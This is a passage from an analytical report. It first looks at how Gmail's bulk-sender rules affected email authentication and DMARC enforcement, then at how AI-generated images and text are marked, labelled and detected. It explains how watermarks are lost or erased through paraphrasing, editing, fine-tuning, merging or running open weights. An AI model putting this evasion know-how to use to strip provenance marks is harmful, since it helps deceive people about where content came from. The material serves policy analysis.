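Supporters of the bulk-sender rules often cite a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, or 265 billion fewer messages. Slavin credits the figure to Valimail and the news site Dark Reading. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* takes it from a Forbes article, which got it from Google. tech360.tv attributes it to Neil Kumaran, the Gmail product manager who had announced the rules a year earlier.

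The claim is plausible, but its only source is Google, which made the rules. Outsiders can't check it because only Google sees all the mail that arrives at Gmail.

Kumaran gave the figure in early October 2024, so it can't cover the whole year, although people now quote it as if it did. If the 65% and the 265 billion refer to the same period, unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

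The figure also doesn't measure how many frauds the rules prevented. When a shop adds a DKIM signature to its newsletter, the number of unauthenticated messages falls, but Gmail users get the same mail as before. Gmail said in 2023 that it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so 265 billion is less than three weeks' worth.

Slavin also attributes a 35% fall in phishing during the 2024 holiday season to the rules. In Google's own account, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) says that users reported 35% fewer scams than a year before, and credits new Gmail security features, including AI models trained to recognise spam and phishing. Wen doesn't mention the sender rules, so although they may have helped, this figure isn't evidence that they did.

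### Gatekeepers get what they test for

The penalties in Google's FAQ vary a great deal:

| Problem with a bulk sender's mail | What Gmail may do |
|---|---|
| It doesn't pass both SPF and DKIM | Refuse it or send it to spam |
| Neither check aligns with the "From" line | Refuse it or send it to spam |
| The domain has no DMARC record | Refuse to help with delivery problems |
| The domain has a DMARC record with p=none | Nothing |

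(The same page also lists an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a record, so the third penalty may be harsher in practice.)

Senders responded to these incentives much as the model of outside pressure would predict. Google tested whether their mail was authenticated, and far more of it now is. Google also asked for a DMARC record, and senders published them. It didn't ask bulk senders to have forgeries of their domains refused, and most of the domains that added records in response haven't done so. Slavin quotes dmarcian's review a year after the announcement, *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024), which found that the "vast majority" of the new domains had stayed at p=none and would probably remain there until Google or Yahoo demanded more.

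Publishing p=none takes almost no work. DNSAI describes a four-minute change, after which somebody ticks a box on a security questionnaire. Enforcement takes much more work, because the owner first has to find every service that sends mail in the company's name. These may include a newsletter tool, a help desk, a payroll provider and a forgotten system set up years ago. SPF checks also fail if they need more than ten DNS lookups, and each outside service uses at least one. DMARCguard found that 4.8% of domains with SPF exceeded the limit.

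A mistake at p=none is harmless, but at p=reject it can block the company's own invoices, which is why Cloudflare calls mistakes costly. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages, of which 2% fail DMARC because of forwarding or a forgotten supplier, and criminals send 50 forgeries in its name. Only 20% of the 250 failing messages are forgeries, so a strict policy would block 200 legitimate messages to stop 50 fake ones. If the company first reduces its own failure rate to 0.1%, only 10 legitimate messages fail, and 83% of failing messages are forgeries. As with default deny for unsigned photographs, a strict policy is worthwhile only once nearly everything legitimate passes, and with email each company has to achieve that for its own domain.

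A rule that requires domains to enforce DMARC can increase enforcement. In 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to move their domains to p=reject within a year. In DMARCguard's scan, 43% of the .gov domains that publish DMARC use p=reject, compared with 21% of .edu publishers and 20% of publishers overall. Universities publish DMARC more often than .gov domains do (84.0% against 76.4%), so the gap comes mainly from the policies they choose. The comparison is rough, because forwarding for alumni makes p=reject harder for universities and many .gov domains belong to states and cities that the order didn't cover.

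Rewards for enforcement have achieved less. Under a standard called BIMI, Gmail, Yahoo and Apple Mail can show a company's logo beside its messages, but only if the company's domain enforces DMARC. The logo is a real credential because marketing departments want it. DMARCguard found BIMI records on 7.5% of the top 10,000 domains and 0.4% of the full list. Gmail also requires a special certificate to show a logo, which makes it less appealing to small organisations.

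Premise 2 of the hopeful argument is that pressure from a few gatekeepers was decisive. Email is stronger evidence for this than HTTPS in that the pressure clearly caused the rise in adoption, but weaker in that much of the adoption was nominal, without enforcement. The same might happen if an AI company's customers asked only whether it had a safety framework.

### Is p=none useless?

Berezin writes that a bare p=none record "protects nobody". Mailbox providers could reply that protecting domain owners was never the main purpose. They want to know who is sending them mail so they can judge each sender by its track record.

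This works at p=none. Herr and Levine explain that if a message passes DMARC, the receiver can assume that the domain's owner authorised it and count it towards that domain's reputation. A failing message might come from anyone, so the receiver shouldn't hold it against the domain. Google's 0.3% limit on spam reports depends on this attribution. Without it, a shop whose mail drew many spam reports could claim that someone else had sent the messages, and a careful shop could be penalised for mail it never sent. Kumaran's complaint in the 2023 announcement that attackers were hiding among badly configured bulk senders was also about attribution.

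For this purpose, coverage is best measured by the share of messages that pass authentication. If TechnologyChecker's figure of 89% is typical, coverage is already high. The system can still be useful despite the remaining failures, because email providers also look at content, sending patterns and complaints.

The big providers' rules may give p=none domains some protection that their owners haven't asked for. Once a domain has become a high-volume sender, Microsoft expects all messages sent in that domain's name to pass DMARC and may reject those that don't. Read literally, this rule covers forgeries, whatever policy the owner has published. Google's page is less clear. It says that Gmail may refuse misaligned mail from bulk senders, but also that failing messages are generally handled according to the domain's policy.

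This protection has large gaps. Google's rules don't cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, the version that companies use, and Microsoft's apply to its consumer services, so neither set protects a finance clerk who receives a forged invoice at work. The clerk's employer may have a good filter, but if the supplier named on the invoice has p=none, it hasn't instructed that filter to reject the message. The rules also don't help when criminals forge a small firm that never sends 5,000 messages in a day.

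So the reply is right about spam and mostly wrong about impersonation. A provider can sort newsletters well even if every domain uses p=none, but a company needs enforcement if it wants nobody to receive fake invoices in its name. Enforcement is also where adoption has stalled.

### Spammers authenticate too

SPF, DKIM and DMARC show which domain is responsible for a message, so spammers can pass these checks by using domains they own. In a Cloudflare analysis that Slavin cites, 89% of the messages blocked as spam had correct SPF, DKIM or DMARC information. In TechnologyChecker's data, about the same share of all messages pass DMARC. The two measures differ, since Cloudflare's seems to count a message that passes any one of the checks. But if they are roughly comparable, a pass alone is hardly any evidence that a message is legitimate.

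Phishers often register a name that resembles a real company's, such as exsamplebank.com, and set up all three standards for it. Their messages pass DMARC because they really do come from the domain in the "From" line. Herr and Levine state that the standard doesn't deal with similar-looking domains, or with false display names such as "Your Bank" in front of an unrelated address. Phishing sites can likewise have valid HTTPS certificates, which show that the operator controls the domain but not that the operator is trustworthy.

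Other attackers exploit a legitimate sender's reputation. Some break into a customer's account at a mailing service and send messages from there. Others look for old SPF records that still authorise domains nobody owns any more. The record for msnmarthastewartsweeps.com, left over from a sweepstake, included two such domains. Attackers took them over and could then send mail that passed SPF for msnmarthastewartsweeps.com.

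Bad-faith adoption does less damage when authentication is used to track senders' reputations than when it is treated as a badge of trust. A spammer who authenticates gives every provider a stable domain name to block, and after each block has to buy a new domain and gradually build its reputation. This may deter a mass spammer, but a criminal seeking one large invoice payment can easily afford a new domain.

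### The cost to small mail operators

The bulk-sender rules don't officially apply to small operators, such as families or village choirs, who don't send 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. But these operators still have to get their mail past filters designed around large companies, and they have nobody to call when their messages disappear.

Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family members, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Gmail usually marks mail from these servers as spam and that Hotmail says they are on a block list. He has considered p=quarantine but fears it would make things worse, and he has no time to process the reports that might show whether it would. Berezin replied that free software can read the reports after an evening's work and that Microsoft has a form for getting off its list, though sometimes nobody answers it.

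Larger senders can also struggle to fix delivery problems. One business commented under Microsoft's announcement of the 2025 rules, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, that Outlook.com had blocked its messages for days even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all showed a pass. Another reader suggested an alignment problem. Gmail helps bulk senders with delivery problems only if they already meet all its requirements.

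Fewer organisations now run their own mail servers. Among domains in Berezin's data that receive email, the share with their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, though the earlier figures come from a somewhat different list of domains. The rules can't have caused most of this decline, since they began only in 2024. Hosted email is also cheaper and easier for most organisations. But authentication gives them one more reason to switch to a large provider, which already has the software and staff to handle it.

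Google Workspace now receives the mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%. If Gmail and Outlook.com keep refusing an operator's mail, the operator can solve the problem by becoming a Google or Microsoft customer.

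## How much AI-generated content carries a mark today

For a mark on an AI image to reach social media users, the generator has to add it, it has to survive editing and uploading, and the platform has to look for it and tell the viewer. Most published figures cover only one of these steps.

### How signed metadata works, and how it gets lost

OpenAI signs images from ChatGPT much as Black Forest Labs signs its hosted ones. The finished file contains the pixels, a C2PA record with their hash, a signature made with OpenAI's private key, and the company's certificate.

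A program that reads C2PA can later check three things. It uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the signature fits the record. It looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If somebody has painted a shark into the flooded street, the two hashes won't match.

Harmless changes can also break the match between a record and its image. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a crawler that looks for these records in images on websites. Of the 15 records listed in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, one had expired and another no longer matched its image. IPTC says such mismatches typically arise when a content delivery network, which stores copies of a website's files to speed up loading, recompresses an image.

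More often the record disappears. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and converting a file to another format can drop the metadata. Social media platforms often strip it automatically, which Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute to saving bandwidth and protecting privacy. The signature can't reveal the loss, because a file that has lost its record looks exactly like one that never had any. Signing makes a record hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it, so it suits credentials much better than disclosure labels.

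### How an image watermark works, and who can read it

The simplest watermark changes individual pixels. An image file stores each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201. A program can therefore write a message in the last binary digit of thousands of these numbers. Saving the image as a JPEG alters many of them slightly, which can erase the message.

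Other methods produce marks that last longer. One changes broader patterns of light and dark, which compression mostly preserves, but this takes more computing power. Another adds the mark while the model is generating the image. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so a developer can hide a pattern in the starting noise and have a detector look for traces of it afterwards.

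Heavy editing can still weaken a watermark until the detector misses it. An unmarked image may also resemble the pattern by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes the detector miss more real watermarks.

Reading a mark is often harder than adding one. Anyone can write software that reads C2PA records, but reading a watermark requires a matching detector, which companies often keep private. In October 2025, only OpenAI's staff could use its detector for the invisible marks in videos from its Sora app, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

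Since 2 August 2026, laws in the EU and California have pushed companies to offer detectors to the public. That month Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 large providers of AI images, video and audio. Seven providers didn't appear to have one. Only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Why the EU code asks for both

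Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single technique yet meets all four requirements, so they ask signatories of the EU code to use signed metadata and a watermark together for images, audio, video and text in document files. Metadata works across different companies' software, while a watermark is harder to lose.

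Suppose 60% of images lose their metadata on the way to the viewer and 10% lose their watermark. If these losses are independent, only 6% of images lose both. In practice the share would be higher, because a drastic edit can destroy both at once. A platform that checks only metadata would still miss 60% of the images.

Text pasted into an email or a web form cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone in these cases.

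### Who has signed

About 190 of the code's 266 signatories had signed by the end of July 2026, a few days before the legal duty began. The marking part had 82 signatories when Indicator checked in August and 103 in November. These signatories include Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and many small consultancies, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI content the code covers.

The European Commission lists several developers of open-weight models among the signatories to the marking part, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Stability AI, which also publish weights, are not on the list. xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Amazon and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, are also absent.

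A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested image generators, they found marks on images from Adobe, Midjourney, xAI and Stability AI's own web tool. Non-signatories that offer AI systems in the EU have the same legal duty as signatories, and companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*. Bontcheva and colleagues write that even following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

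### Which generators mark their images

Rijsbosch and colleagues provide a baseline with their audit of 50 widely used image generators, done before the duty took effect. They chose the generators from Google search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they checked the files for marks and read the companies' documentation and any public code.

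The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 generators (38%). Marking was much more common among companies that ran their own models. Eight of those ten companies marked their images, compared with only 11 of the other 40 generators, many of them apps built on somebody else's model.

The 38% includes five generators that marked only some of their images. The other 14, or 28%, marked them consistently. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, but only five of those used C2PA. The other seven relied on ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. Eight used a watermark, including Google's Gemini, which also added metadata. As far as the auditors could tell, no generator combined C2PA with a watermark, as OpenAI and others have since done.

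Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators could add one to the image, but five of them let users avoid it, for instance by paying for a subscription.

The audit counts ChatGPT and an obscure phone app equally. The share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than the share of generators that added one, because the big companies were the most likely to mark their images. Someone who wanted an unmarked image could still choose from many generators.

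### What is left in published files

As of 1 July 2026, IPTC's crawler had found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. Most of the other sites with records are news outlets, such as *The Astana Times* and *The Kathmandu Post*.

The total behind the 0.22% figure includes ordinary photographs, and IPTC doesn't say how many of the images came from AI, so the figure doesn't show what share of AI images carry a mark. It also doesn't separate images that nobody signed from images that lost their records before publication. The crawler looked only for C2PA and the older kinds of metadata, so it would have missed any watermarks.

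OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design tool, two. None carried the signature of a camera maker or a news organisation, so *h*, the share of authentic images that carry a signature, must have been close to zero on these websites. If a platform had treated unsigned images as suspect, that rule would have covered nearly every press photograph in the sample.

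### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025, *Washington Post* reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained a C2PA record, and posted it on eight social media platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave users any notice. It labeled the video "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, in a description that users had to click to open.

In a larger test at about the same time, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

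Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two leaders, LinkedIn and Pinterest, had the same score because each missed one company out of three, though for different reasons, according to IPTC's comments on the audit. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whose generator wrote the older kind of metadata and no C2PA record. Pinterest read both kinds and recognised the content from Meta and OpenAI, but it couldn't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google used.

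This is a coordination failure, and it is fairly easy to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata. If Meta and Google had done so in a form that LinkedIn and Pinterest could read, those platforms might have labelled nearly everything in the test.

The tests used content from three of the largest AI companies, and the people who posted it didn't try to hide its origin. AI Forensics examined real posts in 2025 and found labels on about half of the TikTok search results that contained AI imagery. Users had added some of those labels themselves, often in a long string of hashtags. The Instagram sample included only 13 posts with AI imagery, and about three of them had a label.

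A label also doesn't show that the mark survived. A platform can read the record, display a label and then delete the record from the file. If someone downloads the image and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has nothing to read unless it can detect the watermark. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) warns that platforms may never build in a detector for every company's watermark, which would leave users to check images themselves.

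### From the generator to the viewer

These losses multiply, as the table below shows for 1,000 views of AI images. The platforms' rate is close to the simple average for the five platforms in Indicator's March audit, and the other rates are invented.

| Step | Rate at this step | Views remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the image | 90% | 900 |
| The mark survives until someone uploads the image | 80% | 720 |
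| The platform finds the mark and shows a label | 45% | 324 |
| The viewer notices the label | 50% | 162 |

Generators mark 90% of the images, but only 16% of views end with someone knowing that the image came from AI. (The audit's rates already include some failures by the generators, such as Meta's missing C2PA records, so the table may count those twice.)

If every generator marked every image, the last figure would rise from 162 to 180. If platforms labelled 90% of the marked images they received, it would double to 324. Once the large developers take part, persuading the rest to join helps much less than getting platforms to label images that are already marked.

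Marking helps least against people who want to deceive. If only 20% of deceptive AI images carry a mark, as in the earlier invented example, and the later losses are the same as before, viewers would recognise such an image as AI in about 36 of 1,000 views.

At this level of labelling, viewers can also infer little from a missing label. Suppose half of all image views are of AI images and authentic images never carry labels. With 324 of every 1,000 AI views labelled, an unlabelled image has a 40% chance (676/1,676) of being AI-generated, compared with 50% if there were no labels.

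HTTPS avoided most of these losses because the browser checks the connection and shows the warning itself. The browser also detects if a page loses its encryption on the way to the visitor.

### Marking text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. A watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the text fits it unusually well.

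In a simplified watermarking scheme, the key and the four preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for each possible next word, with equal odds. When two words are equally good, the model picks the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. About half of the words in human text score 1. In watermarked text, three-quarters of the words chosen this way do, because at least one of two candidates scores 1 three times out of four. The detector counts the words that score 1 and flags a passage if the count is so high that at most 1% of human passages would reach it.

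| Passage | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 200 words, half of them free choices | 90% |
| 50 words, half of them free choices | 25% |
| 200 words, a tenth of them free choices | 5% |
| The first passage after someone changes a quarter of the words | about 7% |

Each word's score also depends on the four words before it, so if somebody changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the scores (0.75 to the power of 5) stay the same. This explains the last row, which may be surprising because three-quarters of the text is untouched.

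OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, may work differently, but its test results show the same pattern. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. The target was to flag no more than 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. Detection rates were much lower for mathematics, where there are fewer words to choose from. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

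A 1% error rate can do a lot of harm if people treat the result as proof. A school that checked 1,000 essays written entirely by its pupils would expect to wrongly accuse the writers of about ten. OpenAI limits the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of such errors. The code allows this restriction for text but not for images that the public may see.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, this now covers older models too, though in six of them the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere it adds no watermark by default, but businesses using some of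 its models through its API can turn one on.

The code requires a watermark only on text longer than 200 tokens. Typical product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so the requirement doesn't cover most fake reviews and automated replies, where AI text can do considerable damage. A lower threshold might not help much, because watermarks are hardest to detect in short passages.

### Does a watermark make writing worse?

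Some writers objected to Anthropic's announcement. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to give up even a little clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Other critics argued that a watermark makes text worse by definition because it influences word choice.

That argument fails if the watermark only replaces the source of randomness. The simplified scheme picks "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others, and neither becomes more common overall. The model also never picks a word that it couldn't have picked without the watermark. The watermark could reduce variety, because the same preceding words always favour the same choice, so someone who asks for many versions of a sentence might get more repetition.

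The experimental evidence also favours the companies, though they produced it. Google DeepMind, which published the method that Anthropic adapted, gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose, however, and a novelist might notice a difference that most chatbot users don't.

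Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied to the critics that quality suffers only in very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed the 200-token limit with major providers for this reason. A short text offers few word choices for embedding a watermark, so making the watermark detectable would require some worse choices. The critics therefore have a point about short texts, but the code exempts them.

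### How much of this is voluntary?

The big companies began marking images before any EU requirement applied. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three others started work on Content Credentials in 2021, and OpenAI added them to DALL-E 3 images in 2024, according to its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). In the audit published in March 2025, eight of the ten companies with their own models were marking images.

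Large developers' early work on marking doesn't prove that they would have done it without the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so by 2025 every large developer knew that a duty to mark content was coming and roughly when. Some had also promised the Biden administration that they would develop marking systems. Their early work was legally voluntary, but they may have done it partly to prepare for a rule or to avoid a stricter one.

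By August 2024, OpenAI had had a working text watermark and a detector for about a year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. The company was divided over releasing them, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. OpenAI introduced a text watermark in October 2026, but turned it on by default only in the EU, where the law requires marking.

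Anthropic also says it introduced its watermark to comply with the AI Act. It marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. An American user's text therefore carries a mark that no European law required, though it probably wouldn't be there without that law. The best counterexample is Google, which by August 2026 already used SynthID on most of its AI text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age.

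About 190 of the code's 266 signatures arrived in the seven weeks between its publication and the start of the legal duty. DMARC adoption jumped similarly around a date set by Google and Yahoo, but a legislature set the date for this duty. The growth in signatures since August is therefore weak evidence that companies will adopt disclosure labels without a law.

Platforms are under less legal pressure to pass the marks on. The code only encourages signatories that run a social media platform or search engine to preserve metadata, whereas China's rules place marking and labelling duties on platforms and users as well as AI companies (Verfassungsblog, *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability*, 2026). The improvement that Indicator measured on four of the five platforms by March 2026 came before the EU's Article 50 marking duty began, and that duty wouldn't have required it anyway.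 David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that its results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His criticism fits Instagram but is too harsh on LinkedIn, which labelled every test post from Google and OpenAI.

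## What happens to marking when anyone can run and change the model

The platform audits used images and videos from hosted services, where the AI company can mark each file before anyone else sees it. Someone who downloads a model can leave the mark out unless the developer has built the marking into the model.

### The user controls the last step

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, perhaps 40% for "grey" and 35% for "overcast". A separate program then picks one. Watermarks like Anthropic's work in that program, not in the model itself.

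A hosted service can watermark text by using a secret key to alter the model's probabilities before it picks each token. Anyone who has the weights can use ordinary software to pick from the unaltered probabilities, which produces text with no watermark to remove. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most advances in text watermarking therefore don't apply to open models. The optional watermark in the FLUX.2 download has the same weakness.

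Signed metadata doesn't solve the problem, because a signature proves who made a record only as long as the signer keeps the key secret. If Black Forest Labs shipped its key with the weights, everyone who downloaded them could sign any file in the company's name, including a genuine photograph they wanted to discredit. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this limit in the EU code, which requires signatories to keep their signing keys confidential except where the setting makes this impossible, such as when the software runs on a user's own machine.

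### Building the mark into the weights

A developer can instead change the weights so that *p* itself carries the watermark. One method is distillation, training one model to imitate another. The developer attaches a watermarking program to the original model and trains a copy to reproduce the altered probabilities. The copy then gives the watermarked words higher probability without the watermarking program, so an ordinary program for picking words will produce watermarked text. The developer publishes the copy and keeps the unmarked original private.

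Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights. Its detector later checks whether a text fits those numbers unusually well.

Some of these marks change which words the model prefers. Anthropic's defence, that its watermark only replaces the source of randomness, doesn't apply to a model that has learned to favour certain words.

### What survives when people change the model

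People often use open models in a modified form. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that sharing edited versions is common. They tested whether watermarks survive four common changes. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models, and fine-tuning trains the model further.

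They put watermarks into Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with about 7 billion weights, and then modified the model in each of these ways. Each version wrote 100 passages of 200 tokens. The model learned the KGW and KTH watermarks, named after their inventors' initials, by distillation. The table shows how many marked passages the detector found with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text.

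| Change to the model | KGW | KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 77–78% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 98–100% | 76–89% | 91–97% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% |
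| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% |

Quantisation and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, however, teaches the model to write like unmarked text. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector found the KTH watermark in 9% of passages, hardly more than the 5% it would flag by chance.

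The merging test is harsher than most real cases, because users can't get the unmarked model if the developer publishes only the marked one. LoRA, a very popular kind of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights, which takes less computation. It also damages the mark less. After 2,500 steps of LoRA training on mathematics, the detector still found KGW in 99% of general passages.

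That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the watermark fades fastest in the subject that the fine-tuning covers. Gloaguen and colleagues found much weaker marks when the fine-tuned models wrote about mathematics. A company that adapts a model to write legal letters might therefore lose the mark in those letters but keep it in everything else.

Longer training helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a trial with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9 billion tokens to teach the watermark instead of about 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 84% of passages, compared with 73% for the shorter training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it found 91%, compared with 66%. But the longer training would be expensive for a large model, and it may not work as well there.

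### Later attempts

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, present OpenMark, a method that tackles two causes of failure. In ordinary distillation, the model learns the watermarking rule imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the original rule. OpenMark trains the model and the detector's rule together, so the rule adapts to what the model can learn. It also estimates which changes to the weights would erase the mark fastest and trains the model to be less sensitive to them.

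They compared it with three earlier watermarks on Llama 3 8B, again letting the detector flag 5% of unmarked text:

| Change to the model | Best earlier method | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 34% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 300 steps | 48% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 23% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned on computer code, 1,500 steps | 30% | 39% |

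OpenMark is clearly better, but after 1,500 training steps the detector still misses most passages. If it may flag only 1% of unmarked text, a more realistic limit for public use, its detection rate after 1,500 steps of training on mathematics falls to 17%. Paraphrasing OpenMark's output with another AI model also reduced detection at the 1% limit, from 92% to 32% after one round and 17% after three.

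A 17% detection rate is too low for judging a single essay, but it could help to judge an account. The detector would flag about 17 out of 100 passages if the fine-tuned model had written them all, and about one if people had. A weak mark could therefore expose a network of fake accounts, provided that the posts are long enough and the network's operator used a marked model. For this purpose, marking is a total-effort problem, so partial coverage is useful.

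Most of this evidence is about text and doesn't directly address the worry about fake photographs. Xue and colleagues also tried a watermark on an image generator and detected 90% of its images at the 1% limit, but they didn't test the watermark's durability in that demonstration.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still list durable watermarks as an unsolved problem. They know of no content watermark designed for models that people routinely fine-tune, merge and quantise in succession. They also cite Gloaguen and colleagues for the claim that quantisation and pruning can make a watermark undetectable. That claim is too pessimistic, since most of the watermarks Gloaguen and colleagues tested survived both changes well.

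Developers don't seem eager to deploy these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and six image and video generators, most of them known for their use in deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned a watermark or any other way of tracing the model. That doesn't prove the models lack one, though. FLUX is one of the six generators, and the FLUX.2 download offers an optional watermark.

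### How the EU's clause on open weights became optional

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025) would have required signatories that released open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. This would have helped other companies that built products on those models to meet their own duties.

Law firms noticed how broad the clause was. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out that it covered open-weight models even though the Act gives them certain exemptions. Slaughter and May's *Is it all becoming clear* noted that the draft imposed duties on models, while the Act's duties apply to systems.

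The clause had gone by March 2026, when the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) appeared. Its introduction explains that the drafters had made parts of the first draft voluntary if they went beyond the Act. It doesn't mention this clause by name, but legal scope was probably one reason for the change. The final text of June 2026 kept marking in the weights optional and softened the rule on removing marks:

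| Version | Marks in open weights | What open-source releases must do about removal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Required | Prohibit it, like everyone else |
| March 2026 | Encouraged | Alert users to the requirement not to remove marks |
| June 2026 | Encouraged | Alert users to the "best practice" of not removing metadata marks |

In the final code, "encouraged" describes measures that are purely voluntary. Bontcheva and colleagues also concede there that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". But they added one commitment, that signatories will not market or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks.

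### Was the clause worth keeping?

WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* says the open-source community's objections were mainly about technical feasibility. The durability tests support those objections, as does the glossary of the December draft, which called the security of such marks "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key, at least in hidden form. Requiring a mark that a routine modification can erase might burden honest developers and give the public false confidence.

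WITNESS accepted that the objections were legitimate, but asked the drafters to restore the clause and use guidance to deal with the difficulties. Its submission proposed that the original developer mark the model during training, that people who fine-tune it preserve the mark where they could, and that sites hosting downloads make sure models kept their marks or received new ones. WITNESS argued that weak techniques were a reason to invest in better ones, and that even imperfect techniques would add some friction.

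This reply is convincing about people who don't care whether their output carries a mark. Someone who shrinks a model to fit a laptop would usually keep the watermark without knowing it was there. The reply is less convincing about people who spread disinformation on purpose, who were WITNESS's main concern. They have the strongest reason to choose an unmarked model, and such models would still be available, because the clause would have bound only signatories, not Alibaba or DeepSeek, and older unmarked models remain in circulation.

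Marks in the weights also reduce a model's performance, though the loss may be small. OpenMark reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy by at most 0.43 percentage points on four reasoning tests. The loss was larger in a test of an AI agent, where task accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked version. Some developers might have refused to sign a code that required such marks.

Dropping the clause therefore probably gave up a fair amount of marking on ordinary content, but little protection against determined deceivers.

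### Why open-source systems still have a duty to mark

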